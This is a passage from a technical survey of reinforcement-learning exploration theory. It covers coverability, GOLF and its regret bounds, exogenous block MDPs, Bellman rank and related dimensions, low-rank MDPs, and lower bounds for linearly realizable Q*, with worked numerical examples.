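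Coverability limits how far a new policy can shift weight between state-action pairs. A sum of squared errors can grow only in proportion to this shift, but a sum of signed errors that is small because of cancellation can grow by any factor. Tests of average errors have the advantage of needing only realizability. Xie and colleagues left open whether coverability and realizability are enough on their own.

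### Rewards that an adversary chooses

GOLF pools transitions from all episodes, so it relies on the rewards staying the same. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2025) studies the setting where an adversary can choose a new reward function for each episode while the transition probabilities stay fixed. The learner sees only the rewards along its own trajectory, and its regret is measured against the best single policy for the whole sequence of rewards. Optimism is awkward here because the learner would have to explicitly estimate each episode's reward function from a single trajectory.

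The algorithm instead explores by seeking information. It keeps a probability distribution ρ over groups of hypotheses, where each group pairs a policy with the transition models under which that policy has the same value function. Before each episode, it solves a game in which the learner picks a distribution over policies and an opponent picks a distribution over models and comparison policies. The opponent's payoff is the learner's expected loss minus 1/η times the information that the episode would reveal. This information combines how far the observations would move ρ with how large the squared Bellman errors of hypotheses drawn from ρ would be. After the episode, the learner updates ρ.

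Coverability bounds the value of the game by a shorter argument than the one for GOLF. Suppose the learner draws its policy π from ρ, and let d^ρ be the average occupancy of such a policy. The change of measure requires a bound on the average, over π, of the sum of d^π(x,a)²/d^ρ(x,a). Replacing one factor d^π by its upper bound C_cov·μ* leaves C_cov times the average of the sum of μ*·d^π/d^ρ. Since the average of d^π is d^ρ, the ratio d^π/d^ρ averages to 1 and the bound is C_cov. The argument needs no burn-in phase and produces no logarithm because it compares each policy with a mixture that already includes it.

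The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the class is complete for every policy and reward function, and that d is at least the coverability coefficient and the number of features. The regret is then of order

d·(H⁵·log²|Φ|)^(1/4)·T^(3/4),

where |Φ| is the number of groups. This was the first bound for this problem that does not grow with the number of transition models, although the learner still needs a class of models to solve the game. An earlier method that estimates the transition model achieves √T, at the price of a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of models. The exponent 3/4 is costly. With d = H = 10 and a million groups, the average regret falls to 0.1 only after about 2 × 10¹⁵ episodes.

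With fixed rewards, the same approach gives regret of order H·√(C_cov·T)·log|Φ|, where Φ now has one group per value function. This improves on the best previous bound from work based on the decision-estimation coefficient, which grew like T^(2/3), but it only matches GOLF's √T rate. It also has a larger factor for the size of the class, log|Φ| where GOLF has √log|F|. For a million functions, these factors are 13.8 and 3.7.

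### Protecting the users behind the episodes

When each episode comes from a patient or a customer, the policy that the learner plays for later users may reveal something about earlier ones. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) gives a version of GOLF that limits this under joint differential privacy. Joint differential privacy requires that replacing one user and their whole trajectory changes the probability of any event concerning the other users' actions and the final policy by at most a factor e^κ, plus a small δ. A smaller κ means more privacy. The definition leaves out the user's own actions because a useful learner has to adapt its actions to the current user. If it included them, regret would have to grow linearly with T even in contextual bandits.

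GOLF's confidence set is hard to make private, because GOLF rebuilds it from all the data after every episode. The private algorithm makes three changes:

- It gives each function f a score, which is η times its value at the start state minus its excess squared loss, summed over the steps. The number η sets the balance between optimism and fit.
- It draws a function at random with probability proportional to an exponential of the score, instead of taking the best one. One trajectory changes any score by at most a constant times H, so it can only slightly change the probabilities.
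- It picks a new function only once every B episodes and plays the same policy in between.

The regret is at most of order

H·√(C_cov·T·log(TH|F|/δ)·log T) + H·(C_cov·T·log T)^(3/5)·(log(T|F|/δ)/κ)^(2/5),

where δ in the logarithms is the probability that the bound fails. The first term is GOLF's own bound, and the second is the price of privacy.

The exponent 3/5 comes from the choice of batch length B. Long batches increase regret because the learner can repeat a bad policy B times before updating it, which adds about H·C_cov·B. Short batches increase regret because the algorithm has to divide its privacy budget among T/B updates, so each draw must be noisier. The noise adds about H·√C_cov·T^(3/4)·B^(−1/4)·√(log|F|/κ). The two terms are equal when B is about (log|F|/κ)^(2/5)·T^(3/5)/C_cov^(2/5). For a million episodes with H = C_cov = 10, a million functions and κ = 1, each batch has about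 4,500 episodes and each term is about 450,000, nearly four times GOLF's leading term of 117,500.

Without the privacy requirement, batches of about √T episodes still give regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Over a million episodes, a learner can then update its policy about a thousand times instead of after every episode, which helps when deploying a new policy is slow or expensive.

T^(3/5) is also the best known rate for private learning without a transition model when the transitions are linear in known features. Two earlier papers claimed √T for that linear problem, but the 2026 paper identifies a gap in their proofs. Their algorithms update the policy only when a matrix that summarises the data has grown enough. The noise added for privacy can make that matrix shrink, which invalidates the bound on the number of updates. Under the same notion of privacy, √T is possible for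 a different linear model in which the learner estimates the transitions.

If transitions are deterministic, a variant of the algorithm achieves the same T^(3/5) rate under realizability alone. A small simulation of this case, with a horizon of 4, two actions and 243 candidate functions, recorded the episode by which each learner had incurred 95% of its total regret.

| Environment | Not private | Not private, in batches | Private, κ = 8 | Private, κ = 5 |
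|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 13 | 24 | 37 | 127 |
| Harder | 31 | 34 | 87 | 218 |

Batches alone added at most 11 episodes, while lowering κ from 8 to 5 added 90 in the easier environment and 131 in the harder one.

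## Exogenous noise: small coverability where older complexity measures are large

GOLF's regret bound is useful wherever C_cov is small, but older theories of exploration already gave guarantees for many such environments. Those guarantees fail when the learner's observations contain irrelevant information that changes over time.

### Rooms, pictures and a television

A block MDP can model a robot that moves between the rooms of a house and sees through a camera. The pictures vary endlessly with the light, but only the room determines what the robot's actions do and which rewards it gets. The environment has a small number of hidden states s, here the rooms, and at each step it draws an observation x, here a picture, from a distribution q(s). No observation can come from two different hidden states, so a decoder φ*, which the learner does not know, maps every picture to the right room.

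Now suppose the robot can also see a television, whose programme changes from step to step regardless of what the robot does. In a block MDP, the hidden state would have to include the programme, so five rooms and 1,000 programmes would make 5,000 hidden states. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) introduced the exogenous block MDP for such cases. Its hidden state is a pair (s, ξ). The controllable part s moves according to P(s,a), while the noise state ξ follows its own law, which does not depend on the action. The two parts start out independent, and a decoder can still recover both from the picture. As in the work of Xie and colleagues, rewards depend only on s and the action.

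Several standard methods for learning a compact representation fail here. HOMER, an algorithm for block MDPs, trains a classifier to tell real transitions from spliced ones. Information about the programme helps the classifier, so the learned representation has a separate state for each combination of room and programme. Predicting the robot's action from two successive pictures filters out the television, but Efroni and colleagues show that it can merge two rooms that have no common predecessor. The robot may then never learn to reach one of them.

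### Why neither pictures nor noise raise C_cov

Let Π be the set of all policies. C_cov is the sum of the reachabilities m(s,a) at the step where that sum is largest. Xie and colleagues proved that C_cov does not increase when an MDP's states are replaced with images from which the states can be decoded, or when noise that the learner cannot influence is added.

The environment draws a new picture each time based only on the room, so a policy that reacts to pictures moves between rooms exactly as some randomized policy that sees only the rooms. It therefore cannot reach a room s more often than the best such policy. Once the robot is in s, it sees a given picture x of s with probability q(x|s), so the reachability of (x,a) is q(x|s)·m(s,a). Summing over all the pictures of s gives m(s,a) again.

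This is why C_cov stayed at 3.4 in the environment with states L and R when a thousand images replaced L. If a thousand equally likely images also replace R, each of R's 2,000 image-action pairs has a reachability of 0.0008. These reachabilities still add up to 1.6, so C_cov is still 3.4.

Noise that persists needs a further argument, because the robot can react to it. Let L and R be rooms, and let the television stay on one of 1,000 equally likely channels for the whole episode. A policy that takes action a on odd channels and action b on even ones reaches L with probability 0.9 on odd channels and 0.2 on even ones. About 82% of its visits to L happen on odd channels, so room and channel are not independent under this policy.

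Such a policy still cannot reach any particular combination more often than the best policy that ignores the television. Fix a target room and a target channel at some later step. Let p(ξ) be the probability that the noise, now at ξ, will be at its target at that step, and let v(s,a) be the highest probability of being in the target room at that step after taking action a in s. The 2021 paper shows by backward induction that the highest probability of hitting both targets after taking a is p(ξ)·v(s,a). The formula holds at the target step. If it holds at one step, it also holds at the step before, because the next room and the next noise state are independent given the present ones and the action, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. Since p(ξ) does not depend on the action, the same action is best whatever is on television.

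The reachability of a room, noise state and action together is therefore the probability of the noise state times m(s,a). Summing over the noise states gives m(s,a), and C_cov stays at 3.4 in the example with the television. In general,

C_cov ≤ |S|·A,

where |S| is the number of controllable hidden states. Chen and Jiang's earlier bound for hidden states would count every combination of room and channel, which gives 2,000 × 2 = 4,000 in the example, while the new bound gives 4.

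GOLF's regret bound therefore holds with |S|·A in place of C_cov when the function class is complete. This was the first guarantee for exogenous block MDPs that allowed random movement between rooms without strong restrictions on the pictures.

### Bellman rank and the OLIVE algorithm

Jiang, Krishnamurthy and three co-authors proposed the Bellman rank in 2017 as a measure of how hard an environment is to explore. Each step h has a table with a row for each policy π and a column for each candidate f. The entry is the average Bellman error of f at step h, in the states that π reaches and for the actions that f ranks highest. The Bellman rank is the largest rank among these tables. If it is n, one can describe each policy and each candidate at step h by a vector of n numbers, so that each entry is the inner product of the two vectors (Krishnamurthy 2022, *Lecture 12*).

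In a block MDP, the average Bellman error of f under π is a sum over hidden states s of the probability that π reaches s times the average Bellman error of f over observations emitted from s. The Bellman rank is therefore at most |S|, whatever the function class.

The OLIVE algorithm from the 2017 paper uses this structure as follows.

1. Among the remaining candidates, pick the one with the highest value at the start.
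2. Play its greedy policy. If the policy earns what the candidate predicted, return it.
3. Otherwise, find a step at which the candidate has a large average Bellman error under its own policy. Discard every candidate whose average error under that policy at that step is large.

The number of rounds grows in proportion to the rank. Like other tests of average errors, OLIVE needs only realizability.

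With a television in view, the sum runs over combinations of room and channel, so the bound on the rank becomes |S|d, where d is the number of noise states. The rank would again be at most |S| if every policy ignored the television, because room and channel would then be independent, but the greedy policy of a wrong candidate may well react to the channel.

The 2021 paper gives an instance with Bellman rank d in which the i-th wrong candidate errs only on channel i. Its average error is then just 1/d, and its policy loses only 1/d, so a learner that tolerates a small loss can ignore these candidates. The Bellman-Eluder dimension of Jin and colleagues takes account of this with an accuracy ε. It is the length of the longest sequence of policies π¹, π², … and Bellman errors b¹, b², … of functions in F such that, for each t and some threshold ε_t ≥ ε,

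|E under π^t of b^t| > ε_t, while the sum over i < t of (E under π^i of b^t)² ≤ ε_t².

Errors of 1/d do not count towards the dimension once ε is at least 1/d.

### Errors that cancel

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) constructs an instance where the errors stay large as d grows. Xie and colleagues used this instance to separate coverability from the Bellman-Eluder dimension.

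A robot starts in a hall with a television on one of d equally likely channels, where d is a power of 2, and the channel does not change. One action leads to the study, with reward 1/2, and the other leads to the kitchen, with reward 3/4, so going to the kitchen is always optimal. If the start state is fixed, an extra first step has to draw the channel. The robot can reach either room with certainty, so C_cov = 2 for every d.

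The class contains Q* and d − 1 wrong candidates. Each wrong candidate assigns the study the value 1 on its own set of d/2 channels and 0 on the others. Any two of these sets share exactly d/4 channels. All candidates have the correct value for the kitchen, and their values in the hall are the backups of their values in the rooms, so the class is complete.

For d = 4, the errors of the wrong candidates in the study are:

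| Candidate | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f¹ | +1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| f² | +1/2 | −1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| f³ | +1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | +1/2 |

The greedy policy of f¹ goes to the study on channels 1 and 2 and to the kitchen otherwise. On those two channels f¹ errs by +1/2 each time, so its average error over all four channels is 1/4. The errors of f² are +1/2 and −1/2, and their average is 0. The same happens to f³, and for larger d to every pair of different wrong candidates. (The 2022 paper prints 1/2 instead of 1/4, which overlooks that the robot visits the study on only half of the channels. The argument still works.)

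Each wrong candidate thus has an average error of 1/4 under its own policy and 0 under the others' policies. The Bellman rank is at least d − 1, and so is the Bellman-Eluder dimension for any ε below 1/4.

Every wrong candidate on this list predicts an average return of (1 + 3/4)/2 = 7/8, more than the 3/4 that Q* predicts, so OLIVE tries all of them before Q* and eliminates only one per round. Their policies achieve an average return of only 5/8, so none is within 0.1 of the optimum.

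Whenever the robot enters the study, every wrong candidate has a squared error of 1/4, whichever policy took it there. Squared errors do not cancel, so GOLF collects evidence against all the wrong candidates at once. With T = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and the constant in GOLF's tolerance β set to 1, all wrong candidates fail the test after 80 visits to the study if d = 1,024, and after 108 visits if d is about a million. The policies enter the study in half of the episodes, so this takes about 160 and 216 episodes respectively. OLIVE would need more than a million episodes for the larger d.

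### The same dimension, but different regret

One could repair the Bellman-Eluder dimension by replacing (E under π^i of b^t)² in its definition with the average of (b^t)² under π^i. Xie and colleagues show that this squared version leads to regret of order

H·√((ε²T + dim(ε))·T·log|F|)

for the best choice of ε, up to logarithmic factors. But it can still be far from C_cov, because the dimension at accuracy ε can be of order C_cov/ε. The best ε is then about T^(−1/3), and the bound grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T.

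Two problems show that no better analysis of the squared dimension could close this gap. Let T be a million and ε = 0.01.

In one problem, the learner has T = 1,000,000 episodes and plays one of 100 slot machines in each. One machine pays out with probability 0.51 and the others with probability 0.50. Telling the better machine from another takes on the order of 10,000 plays, so testing all 100 uses up the episodes. For any learner, there is some choice of the better machine that makes its regret of order T^(2/3) = 10,000.

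In the other problem, every action in the start state leads with probability 0.01 to a room with 100 buttons, and otherwise to a dead end. One button gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. A wrong choice again loses 0.01 reward per episode on average, but one press shows whether a button is the right one. A learner that tries the buttons in turn needs about 10,000 episodes to test them all and loses about 100 reward in total. If the candidates' policies all take the same action in the dead end, C_cov is at most 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2, so GOLF's regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

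In both problems, the squared dimension is about 100, and each wrong candidate has an average error of 0.01 under its own policy and no error under the policies of the other wrong candidates. The definition depends only on whether errors exceed a threshold, so it does not reflect that playing a wrong policy once yields an average squared error of 0.01 in the button problem and 0.0001 in the slot machine problem.

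### The sequential extrapolation coefficient

Xie and colleagues proposed a measure that keeps track of the sizes of the errors. The sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC) is the largest value, over all steps and all sequences of T policies and T Bellman errors of functions in F, of

sum over t of (E under π^t of b^t)² / max{1, sum over i < t of E under π^i of (b^t)²}.

Each term compares the error under a new policy with the squared errors under the old ones. When the learner cycles through the slot machines, each denominator stays at about 1, so a million terms of 0.0001 add up to about 100. With the buttons, each denominator starts to grow after 100 plays of that button, and the sum is about 6.

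If F is complete, GOLF's regret is at most of order H·√(SEC·T·log(TH|F|/δ)). The proof uses the Cauchy-Schwarz step from the earlier analysis of GOLF, with the SEC as one of the two factors. The SEC is at most of order C_cov·log T, and also at most of order (ε²T + dim(ε))·log T for every ε, where dim is the original Bellman-Eluder dimension. It is also at most about n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the version of the Bellman rank that uses average errors for the actions that π takes, rather than those that f ranks highest.

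A measure that covers both cases is useful because this version of the rank can be small for a reason unrelated to coverage. If F is complete and linear in n known features, the Bellman errors are also linear in those features, so the rank is at most n in any environment. For exogenous noise, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) knew of no structural measure other than coverability that is always small (*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*).

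### A guarantee that depends on luck

GOLF's guarantee for the robot requires a complete class, which the learner must build from prior knowledge, most naturally a class Φ of candidate decoders that contains φ*. Krishnamurthy describes building a value class from Φ by including, for each decoder φ, every function that depends only on φ(x) and the action. This class contains Q* because Q* depends only on the room and the action. The logarithm of its size is about |S|·A + log|Φ|.

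In an ordinary block MDP the class is also complete if the tables can hold any value in the allowed range. The distribution of the next picture depends only on the current room and the action, so the backup of any function, even one built on a wrong decoder, is a table indexed by the true room.

This property fails when the television is present. In the example with rooms L and R, suppose that the channel stays the same throughout the episode and that Φ contains a wrong decoder for the second step, which groups L on odd channels with R on even channels. Let g be 1 on this group and 0 elsewhere. In the hall, the backup of g for action a is 0.9 if the channel is odd and 0.1 if it is even. The true decoder maps every picture of the hall to the same state, so a function of its output cannot represent this difference.

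The learner cannot add the missing backup because it cannot compute it. Adding a function for every way of splitting the channels into two groups would be safe in this case, but 1,000 channels can be split in 2^1000 ways. The natural logarithm of that number is about 693, and it grows in proportion to the number of noise states, which is the dependence the learner was meant to avoid. A realizable class of models would also yield a complete class, but the models would have to describe how the television behaves.

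For this reason, Xie and colleagues (2022) called their result for exogenous block MDPs a "luckiness" guarantee. GOLF succeeds whenever F happens to be complete for the environment, but they knew of no general way to build a complete class from a class of decoders.

Earlier algorithms for exogenous noise without completeness relied on other restrictions. Predictive Path Elimination, from the 2021 paper, plays fixed sequences of actions and trains a classifier to predict from the final picture which sequence the robot played. It merges sequences that the classifier cannot tell apart, because they lead to the same room. Since the actions are chosen in advance, they do not depend on the television, so room and noise stay independent in the data. The algorithm needs on the order of (|S|·A)²·H·log(|F|/δ) samples, where F is now the class of classifiers. It also requires movement between rooms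 to be nearly deterministic.

ExoRL, from the 2022 paper, allows random movement, but the learner must see the state as a list of variables instead of a picture. If the list has D variables with K possible values each, and the robot can influence at most k of them, ExoRL needs a number of episodes polynomial in K^k, A, H and log D. With 1,000 two-valued variables of which three matter, K^k is 8 and log D is 6.9, while the full table would have 2^1000 states. ExoRL also collects its data with policies that ignore the noise, and it must learn which variables are safe to use as it explores. Its guarantee assumes that, for each controllable state that can be reached, some policy reaches it with at least a known probability.

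## Trees, large action sets and linear features: problems coverability excludes

Coverability depends only on the dynamics of the environment and the policies in Π, not on the rewards or on how the functions in F generalise across states and actions. C_cov can therefore be very large in problems that a learner can solve quickly.

### Binary trees

Consider a tree in which each of two actions leads to a different child. At step h there are 2^h state-action pairs, and for each of them some policy reaches it with certainty. If Π contains all policies, the reachabilities at the last step sum to 2^H, so C_cov = 2^H, or about a million for H = 20. (A small Π can do better. Each policy's occupancy sums to 1 at every step, so C_cov never exceeds the number of policies.)

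Random play can fail even when C_cov is small, as in the combination lock, where C_cov is 4. *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhry and Ren's notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade, describes a similar failure in a small maze, where a learner moves left five times as often as right. In a corridor of 20 cells, such a learner needs more than 10^13 steps on average to get from the left end to the right, although C_cov is at most |X|·A = 40.

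Whether a tree is hard to learn depends on its rewards. If only one unknown leaf gives a reward, the learner has to search the leaves one by one. But suppose the reward at each step depends only on whether the learner goes left or right at that step, and F consists of functions of the step and the action. This class is complete, and the learner needs to estimate only 2H numbers, which it can do by choosing actions at random. C_cov is still 2^H, because the transitions and the greedy policies have not changed.

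The Bellman rank is at most 2 in this problem. A candidate's average Bellman error at step h is its error for "left" times the probability that the policy goes left, plus the same product for "right", so the policy affects it only through those two probabilities. In the earlier example with a television on one of d channels, C_cov was 2 and the Bellman rank was at least d − 1, which together with this problem shows that neither measure bounds the other.

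### Many actions, few features

Large action sets cause the same problem even without dynamics. In a one-step problem with N actions, such as a contextual bandit, C_cov = N. In the linear case, the average reward of action a is φ(a)·θ, where φ(a) is a known vector of d features and θ is unknown. Chaudhry and Ren present the standard algorithm for this case, LinUCB, which estimates θ by regularised least squares, surrounds the estimate with an ellipsoid of plausible values, and plays the action with the highest reward under any θ in the ellipsoid. Each play narrows the ellipsoid along the features of the chosen action, and the feature space has only d dimensions. The regret over T rounds is therefore of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, for any number of actions.

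With a million actions, 10 features and a million episodes, d√T is 10,000, or an average loss of 0.01 per episode. GOLF's bound in terms of C_cov is at least √(10⁶ × 10⁶), or a million, which is vacuous because no learner can lose more than 1 per episode. GOLF has a smaller bound based on the sequential extrapolation coefficient. The average error of a candidate θ′ under a policy is (θ′ − θ) times the policy's average features, so the Bellman rank is at most d and the sequential extrapolation coefficient is at most about d. For linear functions, log|F| is also of order d, up to logarithms, so this bound is also d√T, up to logarithms.

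### Low-rank MDPs

Features can also describe transitions. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) defines an MDP as low-rank, with rank d, if its transition probabilities factor as

P_h(x′|x,a) = φ_h(x,a)·ψ_{h+1}(x′),

with d-dimensional vectors φ and ψ. Block MDPs are a special case with d = |S|, where φ lists the probabilities of moving to each hidden state and ψ the probabilities that each hidden state emits x′.

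In a low-rank MDP, C_cov ≤ d·A. One proof uses optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies which measurements to take. Let Z be a closed, bounded set of vectors that spans d-dimensional space, and let ρ be the probability distribution on Z that maximises the determinant of Σ = E_ρ[zzᵀ]. Shifting a little weight from ρ to a vector z changes log det Σ at the rate zᵀΣ⁻¹z − d. At the maximum this rate cannot be positive, so zᵀΣ⁻¹z ≤ d for every z in Z. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives, for every z in Z and every vector v,

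(z·v)² ≤ d·E_ρ[(z′·v)²], with z′ drawn from ρ.

Now let z^π be the average of φ_h(x,a) under policy π. The probability that π is in x′ at the next step is z^π·ψ(x′). Apply the inequality to the set of all z^π, with v = ψ(x′), so that ρ is a distribution over policies. Let m(x′) be the highest probability with which any policy reaches x′, and μ(x′) the average probability when a policy is drawn from ρ. Then

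m(x′)² ≤ d·E_ρ[(z′·ψ(x′))²] ≤ d·m(x′)·μ(x′),

because no policy exceeds m(x′). Hence m(x′) ≤ d·μ(x′), and a mixture of policies covers every state within a factor of d. Adding uniformly random actions costs a factor of A.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes the same factor between state coverage and state-action coverage in general. The factor is unavoidable here, since the one-step problem with N actions is a low-rank MDP with d = 1 and C_cov = N. For very large A, the bound d·A is useless. However, if the learner knows φ and the rewards are also linear in φ, the linear functions of φ form a complete class and the Bellman rank is at most d for any number of actions.

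### Coverage of one policy or of Bellman errors

A weaker notion of coverage might include these problems and still make exploration possible, and offline theory offers two candidates. The first, single-policy coverage, was enough for pessimistic algorithms, but Xie and colleagues point out that a distribution covering π* always exists, namely the occupancy of π* itself.

The other candidate counts only errors that functions in F can make. Xie and colleagues define the generalized coverability of F as the smallest C for which some distribution μ satisfies, for every f in F and every π in Π,

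sum over h of E under d_h^π of (f_h − 𝒯_h f_{h+1})² ≤ C × sum over h of E under μ_h of (f_h − 𝒯_h f_{h+1})².

Offline, data from such a μ are enough to learn a good policy if F is complete. Online, the existence of μ is not enough. Xie and colleagues prove that for any |X|, H and C there are environments with two actions, a complete class with log|F| ≤ H·log(2|X|) and generalized coverability at most C, in which finding a 0.1-optimal policy with probability 0.9 takes on the order of

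min(|X|, 2^Ω(H), 2^Ω(C))

episodes, where Ω(·) stands for at least a constant multiple.

The environments are binary trees in which one action at one leaf gives reward 1 and all other rewards are 0. F_h contains, for each state-action pair at step h, the function that is 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere. The backup of such a function is 1 at the single pair that leads to the state in its pair and 0 elsewhere, so F is complete.

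Let μ follow the path to the reward. If a candidate f has no Bellman error on this path, then f_H must be 1 at the rewarded pair, f_{H−1} must be 1 at the pair before it, and so on back to the start, so f = Q*. Every other candidate therefore has a squared error of 1 somewhere on the path. The total squared error under any policy is at most H, so the generalized coverability is at most H. For a smaller C, one uses a shallower tree.

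An online learner does not know the path. When it tries a policy that ends at the wrong leaf, it learns only that this leaf has no reward, so with H = 20 and about a million leaf actions, the search takes around half a million episodes on average. For this class, covering a single policy is enough to cover all Bellman errors.

Xie and colleagues caution that their definition sums errors over steps, and that the lower bound might not hold if μ had to cover each step separately. Their own example would no longer give the bound, because at step H − 1 a candidate can be wrong at any two of the 2^(H−1) pairs and right at all the others. A distribution that covers every such error has to spread its weight over all the pairs, and the best possible coefficient is 2^(H−2), or 262,144 for H = 20.

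### Covering feature directions

For linear functions, Xie and colleagues suggest a stronger condition and ask whether it suffices for exploration. It requires a distribution μ such that, for every policy π, step h and vector v,

E under d_h^π of (φ(x,a)·v)² ≤ C·E under μ_h of (φ(x,a)·v)².

The design argument shows that every environment has such a μ with C ≤ d. This follows from applying the inequality for Z to the set of feature vectors φ(x,a) and averaging over the pairs that π visits. The distribution μ need not put weight on unreachable pairs, since maximising the determinant over mixtures of policies' occupancies gives the same factor.

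The condition therefore always holds and does not constrain the dynamics. If the linear class is also complete, the learner can explore successfully, but this already follows from a Bellman rank of at most d. Chaudhry and Ren attribute this success to data reuse, meaning that episodes from one policy let the learner estimate the errors of every other candidate. These guarantees bound the number of episodes but not the computing time. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (2024) gives an algorithm that is also computationally efficient when there are few actions, but the exponent in its bound grows with the number of actions A.

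Without completeness, covering the features is much less useful in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. *A Tutorial* (2025) notes that feature coverage and realizability are enough to learn a linear function from labelled examples. For reinforcement learning from logged data, Chaudhry and Ren report a theorem of Wang, Foster and Kakade that estimating a policy's value can take a number of samples exponential in H, even if the data cover all feature directions and every policy's Q-function is linear. The errors grow from step to step, as in the earlier example with values θ and 2θ, where any data covered the single feature direction.

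Chaudhry and Ren also describe experiments in which this happened. The researchers took features from a neural network trained to evaluate a target policy, so realizability held at least approximately. On a simulated walking robot, they ran fitted Q-iteration on a million samples from the target policy, then on datasets with random trajectories added. The extra data made the estimates substantially worse.

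### How many actions the linear Q* lower bounds need

Several lower bounds show that knowing the features is not enough for online learning when only Q* is linear in them, even though good feature coverage always exists. These bounds differ in how many actions they require.

Chaudhry and Ren work through an environment that Wang, Wang and Kakade built in 2021. It uses m unit vectors v_1, …, v_m in d dimensions, any two of which have an inner product between −1/4 and 1/4, and m can be about e^(d/128). The environment has m ordinary states and an end state, and the learner starts in a random ordinary state. In state i the learner picks an action j other than i. Let p_ij = v_i·v_j + 1/2, which is between 1/4 and 3/4.

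- An ordinary action j costs p_ij/2. It leads to state j with probability p_ij and otherwise to the end state.
- One unknown action k pays p_ik and leads to the end state.
- At the last step, every action pays p_ij·(v_j·v_k).

The best action in state j is k, which is worth v_j·v_k + 1/2 there. An ordinary action in state i is therefore worth −p_ij/2 + p_ij·(v_j·v_k + 1/2) = p_ij·(v_j·v_k). This is linear in the known features p_ij·v_j, and the unknown parameter is v_k. Action k is worth at least 1/4 and every other action at most 3/16, so there is a constant action gap of 1/16. (State k, where action k is not available, needs separate treatment, but learners almost never visit it.)

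Until the learner plays k or reaches the last step, it learns only which actions are not k. In each episode, it reaches the last step with probability at most (3/4)^(H−1). With d = 2,000 and H = 50, there are about 6.1 million actions. In 10,000 episodes the learner tries at most 500,000 of them, and its chance of ever reaching the last step is below 1%, so with probability above 90% it still does not know k. For the set of all policies, C_cov is at least about m²/4, because at the second step the learner can reach almost any chosen state with probability at least about 1/4 and has m − 1 actions there. This large value fits the problem's difficulty, but C_cov is just as large for an easy linear bandit with m²/4 actions.

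A learner with a simulator, which can query any state-action pair, would solve this environment with d queries at the last step, where the rewards are linear in v_k. Chaudhry and Ren cite a 2019 result that a simulator and a constant gap suffice whenever Q* is linear. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) gives an earlier construction that is hard even with a simulator but lacks a constant gap. Here too the actions correspond to nearly orthogonal vectors, and one of these vectors is the parameter. At the last step, the best action is better than the others by an amount exponentially small in H, and random rewards hide the difference. The difference grows by a constant factor with each step back towards the start, where it is large enough to matter.

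Both constructions need exponentially many actions, but the large action set cannot be the only cause of the hardness, because linear bandits are learnable with any number of actions. Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, proved a lower bound that needs only min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)) actions, which is 10 for d = 10,000 and H = 100. Their bound also rules out the natural trick of replacing one choice among A actions with log₂A binary choices. The learner would need features for the partly made choices, and in general no suitable low-dimensional ones can be found.

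| Setting with linear Q* | Number of actions | Queries or episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, deterministic transitions (2020) | Exponential in min(d, H) | At least min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H)) |
| Episodes only, constant gap (Wang, Wang and Kakade) | Exponential in d | At least 2^Ω(min(d, H)) |
| Simulator, deterministic transitions (2021) | min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)) | At least 2^Ω(min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2))) |
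| Simulator, deterministic transitions (2021) | Any fixed A | At most polynomial in (dH/ε)^A |
| Simulator, random transitions and rewards | Any fixed A | Left open in 2021 |

Polynomial guarantees for any number of actions need assumptions beyond linear Q*. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) lists those that existing algorithms use: full determinism, a gap together with deterministic transitions and start states, or a gap together with a simulator. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) notes that a gap alone does not remove the exponential lower bound for online learners.

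Another solution is to assume that the optimal state values are linear as well. If the optimal state values and action values are both linear at every state, a polynomial number of episodes is enough for any number of actions. The 2021 paper shows that this guarantee fails if linearity holds only at states that some policy can reach. Linearity at unreachable states thus provides information about which states are reachable, which the learner would otherwise struggle to obtain.

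### Averaged density ratios

Liu, Viano and Cevher (2023), in *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage conditions?*, propose to relax coverability by averaging the density ratio instead of taking its maximum. For a power p > 1, their L_p coefficient is

C_p = the smallest value, over distributions μ, of the largest sum over (x,a) of d_h^π(x,a)^p / μ_h(x,a)^(p−1),

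where the largest sum is over policies and steps. They prove that C_p^(1/p) ≤ C_cov and that GOLF's regret is of order H·√(C_p^(1/p)·T·log|F|), up to logarithmic factors, and conclude that this improves on the bound of Xie and colleagues.

The one-step problem with N actions shows that the improvement cannot hold in general. For p = 2, the best μ is uniform and C_2 = N, so for fixed log|F| the bound would be of order N^(1/4)·√T. This is well below the √(NT) regret that any learner must incur in the worst case. The proof treats the sum of √μ(x,a) over all pairs as a constant, but here that sum is √N, and multiplying √C_2 by it gives N again.

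The same happens for every p. The definition implies d_h^π(x,a) ≤ C_p^(1/p)·μ_h(x,a)^((p−1)/p) for every policy. Taking the maximum over policies and adding up the pairs at the worst step gives

C_cov ≤ C_p^(1/p) × the sum over (x,a) of μ_h(x,a)^((p−1)/p).

The right-hand side is the factor that the proof actually produces, so the leading term is never smaller than the one with C_cov.

Liu and colleagues also split Π into the policies close to a reference policy and the rest. They measure ordinary coverability on the nearby policies and add a penalty for how far the others exceed the distribution that covers the nearby ones. This can help when most policies behave alike. In the N-action problem, any two policies that play different actions are as far apart as possible, so the only useful neighbourhood is all of Π, which has a coefficient of N.

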